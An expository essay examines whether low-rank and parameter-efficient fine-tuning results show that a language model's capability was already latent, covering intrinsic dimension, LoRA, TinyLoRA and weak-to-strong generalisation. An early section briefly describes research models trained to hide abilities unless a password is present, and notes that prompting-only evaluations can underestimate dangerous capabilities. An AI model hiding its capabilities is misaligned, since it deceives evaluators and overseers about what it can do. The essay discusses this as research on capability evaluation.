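# Low-Rank and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning as a Test of Whether a Capability Was Already Latent

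## What the test claims and the terms it needs

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods adapt a large neural network to a task by training a small set of numbers and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Engineers use these methods to save memory and storage. Researchers also use them to test whether a model already had an ability. If a language model masters a task after a tiny change, they often conclude that it had the ability all along and that the change only brought it out. Some results make this conclusion tempting. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a model with 7.6 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by training thirteen numbers, or 26 bytes.

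### Training, freezing and the untuned score

A language model computes with large matrices whose entries are called weights, or parameters. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, adjusting every weight slightly to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on much less material, using either demonstrations of a task or rewards for correct answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, also called restricted fine-tuning, trains only a small set of parameters and freezes the pretrained weights, so the model still uses them but training doesn't change them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with W + AB.

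The untuned score is what the model achieves on the task before any fine-tuning, and a low one is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Pretraining optimises for likely continuations of text, so a pretrained model given only a maths problem may well continue with a second problem, as a worksheet would, instead of an answer. The score also depends on wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) documents questions that models got wrong in the original phrasing but right in at least one paraphrase. Some of those successes are probably luck, since each paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess correctly, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

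*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares the answers of four open models with their hidden states, the internal activations from which a model computes its answer. The task was to classify which capabilities a request calls for. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states got 92% to 95% of cases right, while the models' written answers, after four worked examples in the prompt, got 54% to 69%. Part of that gap is weak evidence about the hidden states, because classifiers given only the request's text reached 83% to 86%. On a second set of deliberately deceptive requests, however, the text-based classifiers fell below 39%, while those trained on hidden states got around 60%.

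The clearest demonstration comes from models that researchers build to hide a capability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the models appear to lack abilities they actually have. *The Elicitation Game* also points out that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

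### Elicitation and teaching

A latent capability is an ability stored in a model's weights that its default behaviour does not display. Elicitation is training or prompting that brings out such an ability. Teaching is training that gives the model predictive structure it previously lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They explain that ordinary measurements do not separate elicitation from teaching because both can start from the same score before fine-tuning and both can produce a curve that rises with more data.

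Two of their toy cases show the difference. In the first, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show which kind of reply the user wants, and it need not contain any arithmetic the model lacks. In the second, a task consists of 100 separate concepts, and the learner must see each one at least once. If examples arrive at random, this takes about 520 examples on average, and clever formatting can't reduce that number.

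A rival definition is based on outputs instead of stored structure. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already accessible behaviours more likely from training that expands the set of behaviours the model can reach. The two definitions usually give the same result, but they would differ for a model that stores all the pieces of a skill yet has practically no chance of ever assembling them unprompted. The paper also warns against using the training method to infer which kind of change occurred. Good demonstrations can transmit behaviour the model would not have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning under tight constraints may only amplify behaviour that was already accessible.

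The distinction matters for capability evaluations, the tests developers and regulators use to judge whether a model can do something dangerous. *Bits That Count* argues that a model that has a dangerous skill and lacks only the right prompt poses a very different risk from one without the skill. If the skill is already there, someone with a few examples and little computing power may unlock it; otherwise, they must supply the missing information. An evaluator who only prompts the model may therefore underestimate what it can do, while one who fine-tunes it heavily may teach it the skill being tested and then report that it was already there.

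It also matters for weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced these experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, serves as a ceiling. The large model could learn to copy its supervisor's errors, but the researchers hope the supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". On language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Strong models usually closed about a tenth of the gap when predicting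 which chatbot replies people prefer.

To estimate how much of this is elicitation, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted test questions by which models answered them correctly, over twelve pairs of models and fifteen tasks. The student answered 71.9% of questions correctly where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, which they attribute to elicitation. They attribute its 42.2% accuracy where the ceiling model was wrong and the supervisor right to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. The second figure likely overstates the transfer, because these are classification tasks with two possible answers, and any retrained copy of the strong model would get some of those questions right by chance. Still, gains were larger where the two models in a pair made less similar mistakes, which is hard to explain by elicitation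 alone.

Theoretical models can show weak-to-strong training either eliciting a capability or teaching one, depending on what the strong model has at the start. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the strong student a hard general skill and has the weak teacher supply an easier, specialised one. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) give the student a small subspace that contains the relevant feature, but not the feature's direction within it, and prove that training on weak labels finds the direction. They call this elicitation, though one could fairly object that the student has learned the direction, which it did not have before. Real cases will often be mixtures of this sort, so a capability may be neither fully latent nor fully absent.

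### The sufficiency test, premise by premise

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, describe a "parametric view" on which adaptation must be superficial because so few parameters need to change. Written out, the sufficiency test looks like this:

1. A small update brings the model to the score that full fine-tuning reaches on the task.
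2. An update that small cannot carry the task.
3. So the model already held it, and the update elicited it.

An experiment can establish the first premise. The second is usually assumed, often without being stated, but the argument depends on it. If the update included every weight, the first premise would be trivially true, because full fine-tuning matches itself, but nobody would take that as proof that the ability was latent. Matching full fine-tuning with a small update is more impressive only because we assume the update was too small to encode the task.

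Whether a low-rank update could have taught a capability depends on the update's capacity relative to what the task would demand of a model with nothing useful stored. The share of weights trained doesn't measure this. The smallest LoRA for Llama3-8B, which has rank one, trains about 3 million parameters according to Morris and colleagues, or about 0.04% of the model. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 6 megabytes, while a well-known instruction-tuning set of 750,000 tokens takes up roughly 3 megabytes as plain text. The adapter therefore has nominal room for the whole training set twice over. Its usable capacity is lower because, as Donoway and colleagues note, training rarely stores anywhere near 16 bits of information per parameter.

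Thirteen parameters, by contrast, hold only 208 bits at 16 bits each. That seems too few to encode English comprehension and multi-step arithmetic, but easily enough to select one stored way of responding from a vast number. The second premise therefore looks strong here, though only because the task is complex, since 208 bits might be plenty to teach a model to sort texts by a single keyword. Even where the premise holds, it doesn't establish what the update selected. Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

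### Gap recovered

Small updates seldom match full fine-tuning exactly, so the first premise needs a measure of how close they come. Gap recovered is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that the restricted method achieves:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{restricted} - \text{untuned}}{\text{full} - \text{untuned}}$$

In the thirteen-parameter experiments, the average score on six maths benchmarks was 40.3 untuned, 50.1 after training thirteen parameters and 55.2 after full fine-tuning. The small update gained 9.8 of the 14.9 points that full fine-tuning gained, so it recovered 66% of the gap. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses the same measure and reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to 50% of the gap.

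The average hides a good deal. The table applies the formula to each benchmark's scores from Morris and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Untuned | 13 parameters | Full | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 103% |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 74% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 38.6 | 11% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 40.4 | 60% |
| AIME24 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 76% |
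| AMC23 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 75% |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |

On GSM8K, full fine-tuning gained only 3.5 points, so the 103% mostly reflects a small denominator. On Minerva Math, the gap between the untuned and full scores was substantial, and training thirteen parameters closed hardly any of it. The untuned score is also suspect. The model had already been instruction tuned, so "untuned" means only that it had not yet had this maths training, and the untuned and full scores come from a different paper. For GSM8K, the text of *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* puts the untuned model at 76%, but its results table puts it at 88.2%, so the apparent gain from training changes by about twelve points depending on which figure is correct.

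Weak-to-strong papers use a confusingly similar name, "performance gap recovered" or PGR, for a different ratio. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) uses another model, the weak supervisor, as its baseline, and it restricts the quality of the labels rather than the number of trainable parameters. Averages from Goel and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can change the result. Their strong students started at 75.1%, and the supervisors scored 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% when trained on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% when trained on correct labels. Measured from the supervisors' score, as PGR requires, the students recovered 3.3 of 7.1 points, or 46%. Measured from their own starting point, they recovered 7.4 of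 11.2 points, or 66%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports PGRs of 0.23 for human researchers and 0.97 for AI agents, which are not comparable with gap recovered from a LoRA experiment.

### The broader hypothesis, and when a pass means anything

The test draws on a general claim about where language models get their abilities, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the later tuning that makes a model a usable assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

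"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" argues that if tuning mostly teaches format, a small set of examples should be enough. The paper tests this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to those of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. This experiment restricts data, whereas the sufficiency test restricts parameters, but the reasoning is the same.

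The reasoning has the same weakness. The hypothesis correctly predicted that little tuning would suffice, but other explanations might predict that too. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies support the hypothesis only to a degree and do not measure how superficial the change was. Other critics, whom Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite, found that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training. Part of the disagreement is over undefined words like "knowledge", so Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length.

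Probability gives a cleaner way to say what the test needs. Call it a success when the small update recovers some share of the gap that the experimenter fixed beforehand. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{latent} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{latent})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{latent})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{absent})}$$

A success is informative only if it is much more likely when the ability is latent than when it is absent. If the adapter has enough capacity to teach the task from scratch, the two probabilities in the last fraction are about equal, and a success is almost no evidence that the ability was latent. A failure can be equally uninformative if the update was too small or too badly trained to bring out even a latent ability. The second premise is that P(success | absent) is small, and the most direct way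 to check it is to train the same small update on a model that certainly lacks the ability.

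## Training inside a small random subspace

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced random-subspace training to measure how hard different problems are for a neural network. Its networks all started from random weights, so they had no stored ability to bring out. Researchers at Facebook later applied the same procedure to pretrained language models, where the small intrinsic dimensions they found looked like evidence of latent abilities.

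### The procedure

Write all the weights of a network as one long list θ with D entries. Ordinary training adjusts all D of them. Subspace training adjusts a much shorter list z with d entries:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

1. Freeze the starting weights θ₀. These are random for a new network and pretrained for a language model.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, scale each column to length one, and freeze it too.
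3. Set z to zero, so that the network starts exactly at θ₀, and train only z. Changing one entry of z moves all the weights at once, in a fixed random combination.
4. Repeat with larger values of d until the score reaches 90% of what full training achieves.

The smallest d that passes is the measured intrinsic dimension, or d90.

Li and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why random directions can work. It has 1,000 numbers in ten blocks of a hundred, where the first block must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. This imposes only ten constraints, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost surely meets a solution set that large, and training did first succeed at d = 10. Intrinsic dimension here means the codimension of the solution set, which is D minus the set's dimension. *Formalizing the Intrinsic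 Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) builds its formal definition on the same idea. Nobody can calculate the codimension for a real network, so the search over d estimates it, and the estimate also depends on whether training finds the solutions that exist.

d90 depends on the starting point as well as the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the loss around a solution is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Two problems with the same bowl and the same distance from start to solution can need different values of d, depending on whether that distance lies along steep or flat directions. d90 might therefore reveal something about pretraining, which changes the starting point.

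### Small numbers with nothing pretrained

Li and colleagues measured d90 for image classifiers and for agents that learn to play games or control simulated bodies. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network, such as LeNet, slides small filters across an image.

| Task | Network | All weights | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
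| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Pong from pixels | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

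A LeNet with random weights can't recognise digits, but it can learn to if we train just 290 numbers. Under the sufficiency test, digit recognition would count as latent in the random network, which is absurd. The test fails here because its second premise, that an update this small can't encode the task, is false. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't show by itself that a capability was latent.

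Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the ordinary way to check whether any tiny network could reach 90% of full performance on MNIST. At most levels of accuracy, the smallest network that succeeded had more trainable parameters than a big network trained in a random subspace. The big network's advantage seems to be redundancy. Across twenty fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, d90, the subspace dimension needed to reach that 90%, differed by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every added weight added one more direction in which a solution could move without getting worse.

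The experiments on scrambled data separate several things that can make d90 low. When Li and colleagues applied one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, the fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, because its architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. LeNet went from 290 dimensions to 1,400, because its filters are designed for images in which nearby pixels are related. A low d90 can thus reflect what the designers built into the architecture before training.

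"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" also reports results for 50,000 digit images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. A network with a d90 of 750 on the correct labels needed 190,000 dimensions to reach 90% training accuracy on the random ones, or 3.8 dimensions per label. With a tenth of the images, it needed 90,000, or 18 per label. This is encouraging for the sufficiency test because it shows that small subspaces limit how much arbitrary material training can put into a network, even if they leave room for a digit classifier.

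### Applying it to pretrained language models

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked why fine-tuning hundreds of millions of weights can work with only a few thousand examples. They set θ₀ to the pretrained weights of BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models trained to fill in hidden words.

A practical obstacle is the size of P. For RoBERTa-Large and d = 1,000, an ordinary random matrix would take up 1.42 terabytes. The Fastfood transform avoids storing it by using a product of simple matrices:

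$$M = HG\Pi HB$$

The matrices act from right to left. B flips the signs of the entries of z at random. H, a Hadamard matrix of +1s and −1s with orthogonal rows, mixes all the entries. Π shuffles them, G multiplies each by a random number from a normal distribution, and H mixes them again. The result behaves much like multiplication by a dense random matrix. Stacking independent copies produces as many outputs as the model has weights. This requires storing only about D numbers instead of D × d, and a fast algorithm for multiplying by H cuts the work to roughly D log d steps.

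Aghajanyan and colleagues also introduced a structure-aware variant. A plain random projection spreads the update over the layers without regard to which ones matter for the task. The variant takes m of the d trainable numbers, one for each of the m layers, and uses them as learned scale factors:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i P(z)_i$$

Here i indexes the layers and z has d − m entries. Training can now make the update large in some layers and small in others.

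They tested both methods on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and on QQP, where it is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP has about 363,000. The subspace also included the small classifier on top of the model, so d is the total number of parameters they trained.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, structure-aware | QQP, plain | QQP, structure-aware |
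|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large fit in less than a kilobyte, but an untrained LeNet learns to recognize digits with 290, which is not many more. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison. This makes it hard to infer from d90 whether a capability was already latent, because no particular value separates elicitation from teaching.

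Aghajanyan and colleagues' measurements during pretraining are better evidence. They trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 on six language tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, although the pretraining data did not include the task datasets. Yelp review sentiment, an easy task, had a lower d90 throughout than ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool language models. The architecture and method stayed the same, so pretraining must be responsible for the fall. The target score probably rose during pretraining too, since each checkpoint had to reach 90% of its own fully fine-tuned score.

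It's less clear what pretraining contributed. It may have given the model an ability to recognise paraphrases, or it may have given it good representations of word meaning, from which training a few hundred numbers can produce that ability. Intrinsic dimension would fall in both cases. Aghajanyan and colleagues describe d as the task's minimal description length (the shortest specification of it) given the pretrained model. This seems fair, but a short specification can still contain something the model lacked.

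Larger models also had lower intrinsic dimensions. Pretraining a matched series of RoBERTas would have cost too much, so Aghajanyan and colleagues compared existing models from eight families on MRPC. These models differ in training data and method as well as size, and at around 100 million parameters the method affected intrinsic dimension considerably. But Li and colleagues found that size hardly affected d90 in networks that weren't pretrained, so the trend in language models probably comes from what larger models learn rather than from their size alone.

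### The link to generalisation

If d numbers, a random seed and the public pretrained weights are enough to rebuild a fine-tuned model, then training chose it from a fairly small set of possible models. It's harder to find a model in a small set that fits the training data by luck. Aghajanyan and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error rate for new examples:

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right)$$

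In this formula, m is the number of training examples. For BERT-Base on MRPC, √(d/m) is about 0.66 with d = 1,608. With all 110 million parameters it is about 170, which is too large to be a useful limit on an error rate, since an error rate can't exceed 1. The O notation omits a constant factor, so these figures show only the scale. The bound also covers only models trained inside the subspace.

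Among checkpoints from their single pretraining run, those with lower d90 did better on held-out data and had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. But later checkpoints tend to be better at most things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intrinsic dimension. For the sufficiency test, the bound helps to exclude memorisation, but the update could still have taught a simple rule that generalises.

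### Directions taken from fine-tuning

Random directions are a wasteful choice if better ones are available. Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, got theirs from fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on a task in the ordinary way and saved the weights after each epoch, usually 32 times. They then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions along which each layer's weights had travelled. Starting again from the pretrained model, they used those directions as P and trained 32 numbers per layer (64 for the largest dataset). These are average scores over eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark:

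| Model | Main layers frozen | Random subspace | Task-specific subspace | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.8 | 72.5 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa | 57.0 | 71.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 |

The random subspaces recovered 22% of the gap above the frozen score for BERT and 50% for RoBERTa, while the task-specific ones recovered 93% and 96%. Both kinds of subspace had the same number of trainable directions, so we can infer little about what an update can do from that number alone.

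I would not treat the 32 numbers as evidence of latency.

The directions came from a full fine-tuning run on the same task, so P already contained much of what that run had learned. Even if a run taught the model something entirely new, its saved weights would provide directions in which adjusting a few numbers would be enough to reproduce the result. Zhang and colleagues also left the final classifier and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, fully trainable, and the embedding layer alone has tens of millions of weights. With its main layers frozen, RoBERTa scored 82.8% on QQP, just over 90% of the 91.7% it reached with full fine-tuning.

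Using directions from other tasks avoids some of this circularity. Zhang and colleagues combined the eight tasks into one eight-dimensional subspace, then removed the direction for the task being tested. BERT averaged 76.5 in the remaining seven dimensions, compared with 70.8 in eight random dimensions. RoBERTa averaged 75.6, compared with 60.0. This could mean that the pretrained models contain structure that many tasks share. But several GLUE tasks resemble each other, and on RTE, a small inference dataset, BERT scored 75.2 with directions from other tasks and only 66.9 with full fine-tuning. The most likely explanation is that these directions carried over something learned from the larger inference datasets, although RoBERTa showed no similar gain.

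### Ten to a hundred randomly chosen weights

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a simpler subspace, training randomly chosen individual weights and freezing the rest. This amounts to using a P with a single 1 in each column. The paper treats elicitation as fine-tuning under a limit on information and studies how few parameters must be trained to reach a given score.

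Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, but recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, and model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and when more computing power was spent on each answer. The counts are upper bounds because a better choice of weights might achieve the same recovery with fewer parameters.

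Suppose such a curve is logistic in the logarithm of the parameter count, with 50% recovered at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. Then 10 parameters would recover about 19% and 1,000 about 81%, so the ability would not appear suddenly at any point. The reported parameter count would depend on the threshold chosen, rising from roughly 900 for 80% recovery to 10,000 for 95%.

The paper suggests that this relationship might help tell elicitation from teaching. In its simplified picture, each trained parameter helps to encode how to access knowledge that the model already has. Pointing to stored knowledge should take few parameters, whereas an update that teaches must also hold the content, so its curve should rise at a higher parameter count. The paper presents this as a potential route to a test, not a finished one. A test would require measuring the curves for tasks that the model certainly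 lacks and checking how far they lie from the elicitation curves.

The first half of the gap is also the easier half to explain away. Donoway and colleagues point out that models learn an answer format quickly and from little information, so ten parameters might only stop a pretrained model from rambling. They also argue that the useful quantity is bits per trained parameter. They measure the bits with excess description length, which estimates the generalisable information that training adds. Small adapters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when the task needs elicitation, and at 1 bit or more per parameter when it needs teaching.

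Random individual weights can also be a reasonable set of directions to train at larger sizes. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* found that training a random selection of them was competitive with LoRA at a similar number of parameters.

### What moves the number

Li and colleagues first tried to measure the dimension needed to reach 100% of full performance, but the result varied widely. It could approach the full parameter count, D, when the fully trained model was very well tuned, and drop sharply when training in the subspace reduced overfitting and slightly raised accuracy. They settled on 90% as a compromise that was robust to small amounts of noise.

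A network that reaches 90% of full-training accuracy may have recovered much less than 90% of the gap between guessing and full training. On MNIST, guessing among ten digits gets about 10% and full training about 99%, so a network at the 90% threshold has recovered 89% of the gap. On MRPC, always answering "paraphrase" gets 68.4% and the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base of Zhang and colleagues gets 89.3%, so a network at the threshold, 80.4%, has recovered only 57% of the gap. This is probably one reason why a few hundred dimensions are enough to pass in the work of Aghajanyan and colleagues, while *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports needing thousands of parameters to recover 95% of the gap. The sufficiency test should therefore use a threshold based on the share of the gap recovered.

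d90 also depends on which model sets the performance threshold. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet (a deeper convolutional design) needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach the threshold set by LeNet, and 20,000 to 50,000 to reach the one set by its own full training, which performed much better. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects d90 partly in the same way. Li and colleagues generally measured higher values with Adam than with plain gradient descent because full training with Adam produced better models, which raised the threshold. A threshold of 90% of full-training performance is meaningless if full training fails, as it did in their fully connected networks with more than five hidden layers, even though subspace training worked there.

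A fixed projection can itself hinder training. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Gressmann and others, who got better results by redrawing the random subspace during training. Redrawing may be good engineering, but it invalidates the test because the accumulated update is no longer confined to d dimensions.

The largest effect comes from how the answer is written. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on the GSM8K maths problems with the solutions written in fourteen different formats. Instead of random projections, which train poorly on large models, they used LoRA adapters of increasing size to find the smallest one that reached the same training accuracy for each format.

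| Form of the training solutions | Trainable parameters needed | Test accuracy after full-capacity training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 14.9% |
| One or two sentences of explanation | 3.9 million | 59.0% |
| The same, with four irrelevant steps added | 2,730 million | 41.3% |
| Program code that a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 62.8% |

The answer-only figure exceeds the size of the model, which is possible because a full-rank LoRA trains two matrices for each one it modifies. Test accuracy was so low that most of that capacity probably went into memorising answers, much as in the experiment with random digit labels. An evaluator who trained small adapters on bare answers would conclude that the model had no latent ability to solve these problems, but could easily conclude the opposite after training them on short explanations.

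## Low-rank adapters, from rank one to thirteen parameters

Unlike random-subspace training, which fixes the directions of change before training starts, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learns the directions and limits only how many each weight matrix gets. Hu, Shen and colleagues (*LoRA*, 2021) took the idea from the intrinsic-dimension results. They reasoned that if fine-tuning works inside a small random subspace, the change to each matrix might also need only a few directions. LoRA has since become the "de facto standard" for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026).

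### What a rank-one adapter can change

For a frozen weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the matrix with its adapter is:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially matches the original. The adapter has r(d + k) trainable parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-one adapter for it has 8,192 parameters, or one for every 2,048 weights.

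At rank one, A is a single row and B a single column. The adapter multiplies the layer's input by A to get one number, then adds B, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. So it can respond to only one pattern in the input, and only by shifting the output along one direction. This is a very limited change to one matrix, but a large language model has hundreds of matrices, and training picks a pattern and a direction for each.

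A rank-one adapter can also be larger than its name suggests. Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, which takes 4.7 million parameters at rank one. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, the rank-one adapter scored 73.4%, a rank-64 adapter 73.5% and full fine-tuning 73.8%. On MultiNLI, a set of inference questions, the same three methods scored 91.3%, 91.4% and 89.5%. The choice of matrices mattered more than the rank, since adapting only one of the two at rank one lowered the WikiSQL score to 68.8%.

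Hu and colleagues did not expect small ranks to work for every task. They suggest that if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text, retraining the whole model could certainly do better than a low-rank update.

The LoRA paper also measures how strongly a pretrained matrix in one layer of GPT-3 already acted along the directions that a rank-four update used. The strength was 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along the matrix's own four strongest directions. The update had a size of 6.91, so it amplified the directions it used about 21-fold (6.91/0.32). The paper suggests that LoRA may amplify features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise.

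This fits elicitation, but the comparison with random directions is weaker evidence than it looks. Gradient descent builds each update to a matrix out of the inputs that reach it, and similar inputs shaped the pretrained weights. An update that taught the model something new would probably also overlap with the pretrained matrix more than random directions do.

### Shrinking the adapter to a few shared numbers

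A LoRA adapter can't have fewer than d + k parameters per matrix. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, got below this with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest components of W, freezes them, and trains a small r by r matrix R between them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}$$

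V holds the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the strengths. R has r² trainable parameters, however wide the model is. At r = 1, R is a single number, and training can only strengthen or weaken the matrix's strongest component. With a larger r, training can also connect the input direction of one component to the output direction of another.

These directions come from pretraining alone. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a fine-tuning run on the same task, which made the evidence from their small parameter counts circular. LoRA-XS avoids that problem, but it assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights in roughly the same directions as pretraining did. Bałazy and colleagues found that the pretrained directions beat random ones on several language tasks, though random directions did about as well on SST-2, a sentiment task.

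The LoRA update that Hu and colleagues examined in GPT-3 mostly avoided the matrix's strongest directions, while LoRA-XS can use only those directions, yet both methods work. Quite different small updates can apparently produce similar behaviour, so it would be a mistake to conclude too much from the particular one that training finds.

LoRA-XS still needs at least one parameter per matrix, or 560 for a Llama model with 80 layers of seven matrices. Morris and colleagues removed this floor with TinyLoRA, which keeps the LoRA-XS formula but builds R from fixed random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ and trains only their weights v₁ to vᵤ:

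$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u$$

Several matrices can then share the same v. If each group of t matrices shares one v, a model with n layers and m adapted matrices per layer has nmu/t trainable parameters. If all the matrices share one v, the model has only u trainable parameters, and u can be 1.

The main experiments use r = 2. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the headline result, has 196 matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, so thirteen parameters probably means one number for each group of up to sixteen matrices. For every matrix in its group, the number sets how much to add of a fixed, random mix of that matrix's two strongest components. It is hard to see how anyone could write grade-school arithmetic into a model this way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to prove limits on a tuned model's error, which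 also relies on the link between small updates and generalisation.

### Thirteen parameters on grade-school maths

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 problems in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to predict the tokens of written solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote four answers to each problem, a program checked whether the final answer was exactly right, and the training algorithm (GRPO) made the better answers more likely. They tried seven learning rates at each adapter size, kept the best, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

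Reinforcement learning scored 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised training scored 83% and 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, and the model has to learn those too.

This comparison is a reason for caution when a model fails the sufficiency test. Both training runs used the same model, problems and number of trainable parameters, so any ability that appeared with reinforcement learning was also available to supervised training. An evaluator who had tried only supervised training would have seen a much smaller effect and might have concluded that the model had little latent ability.

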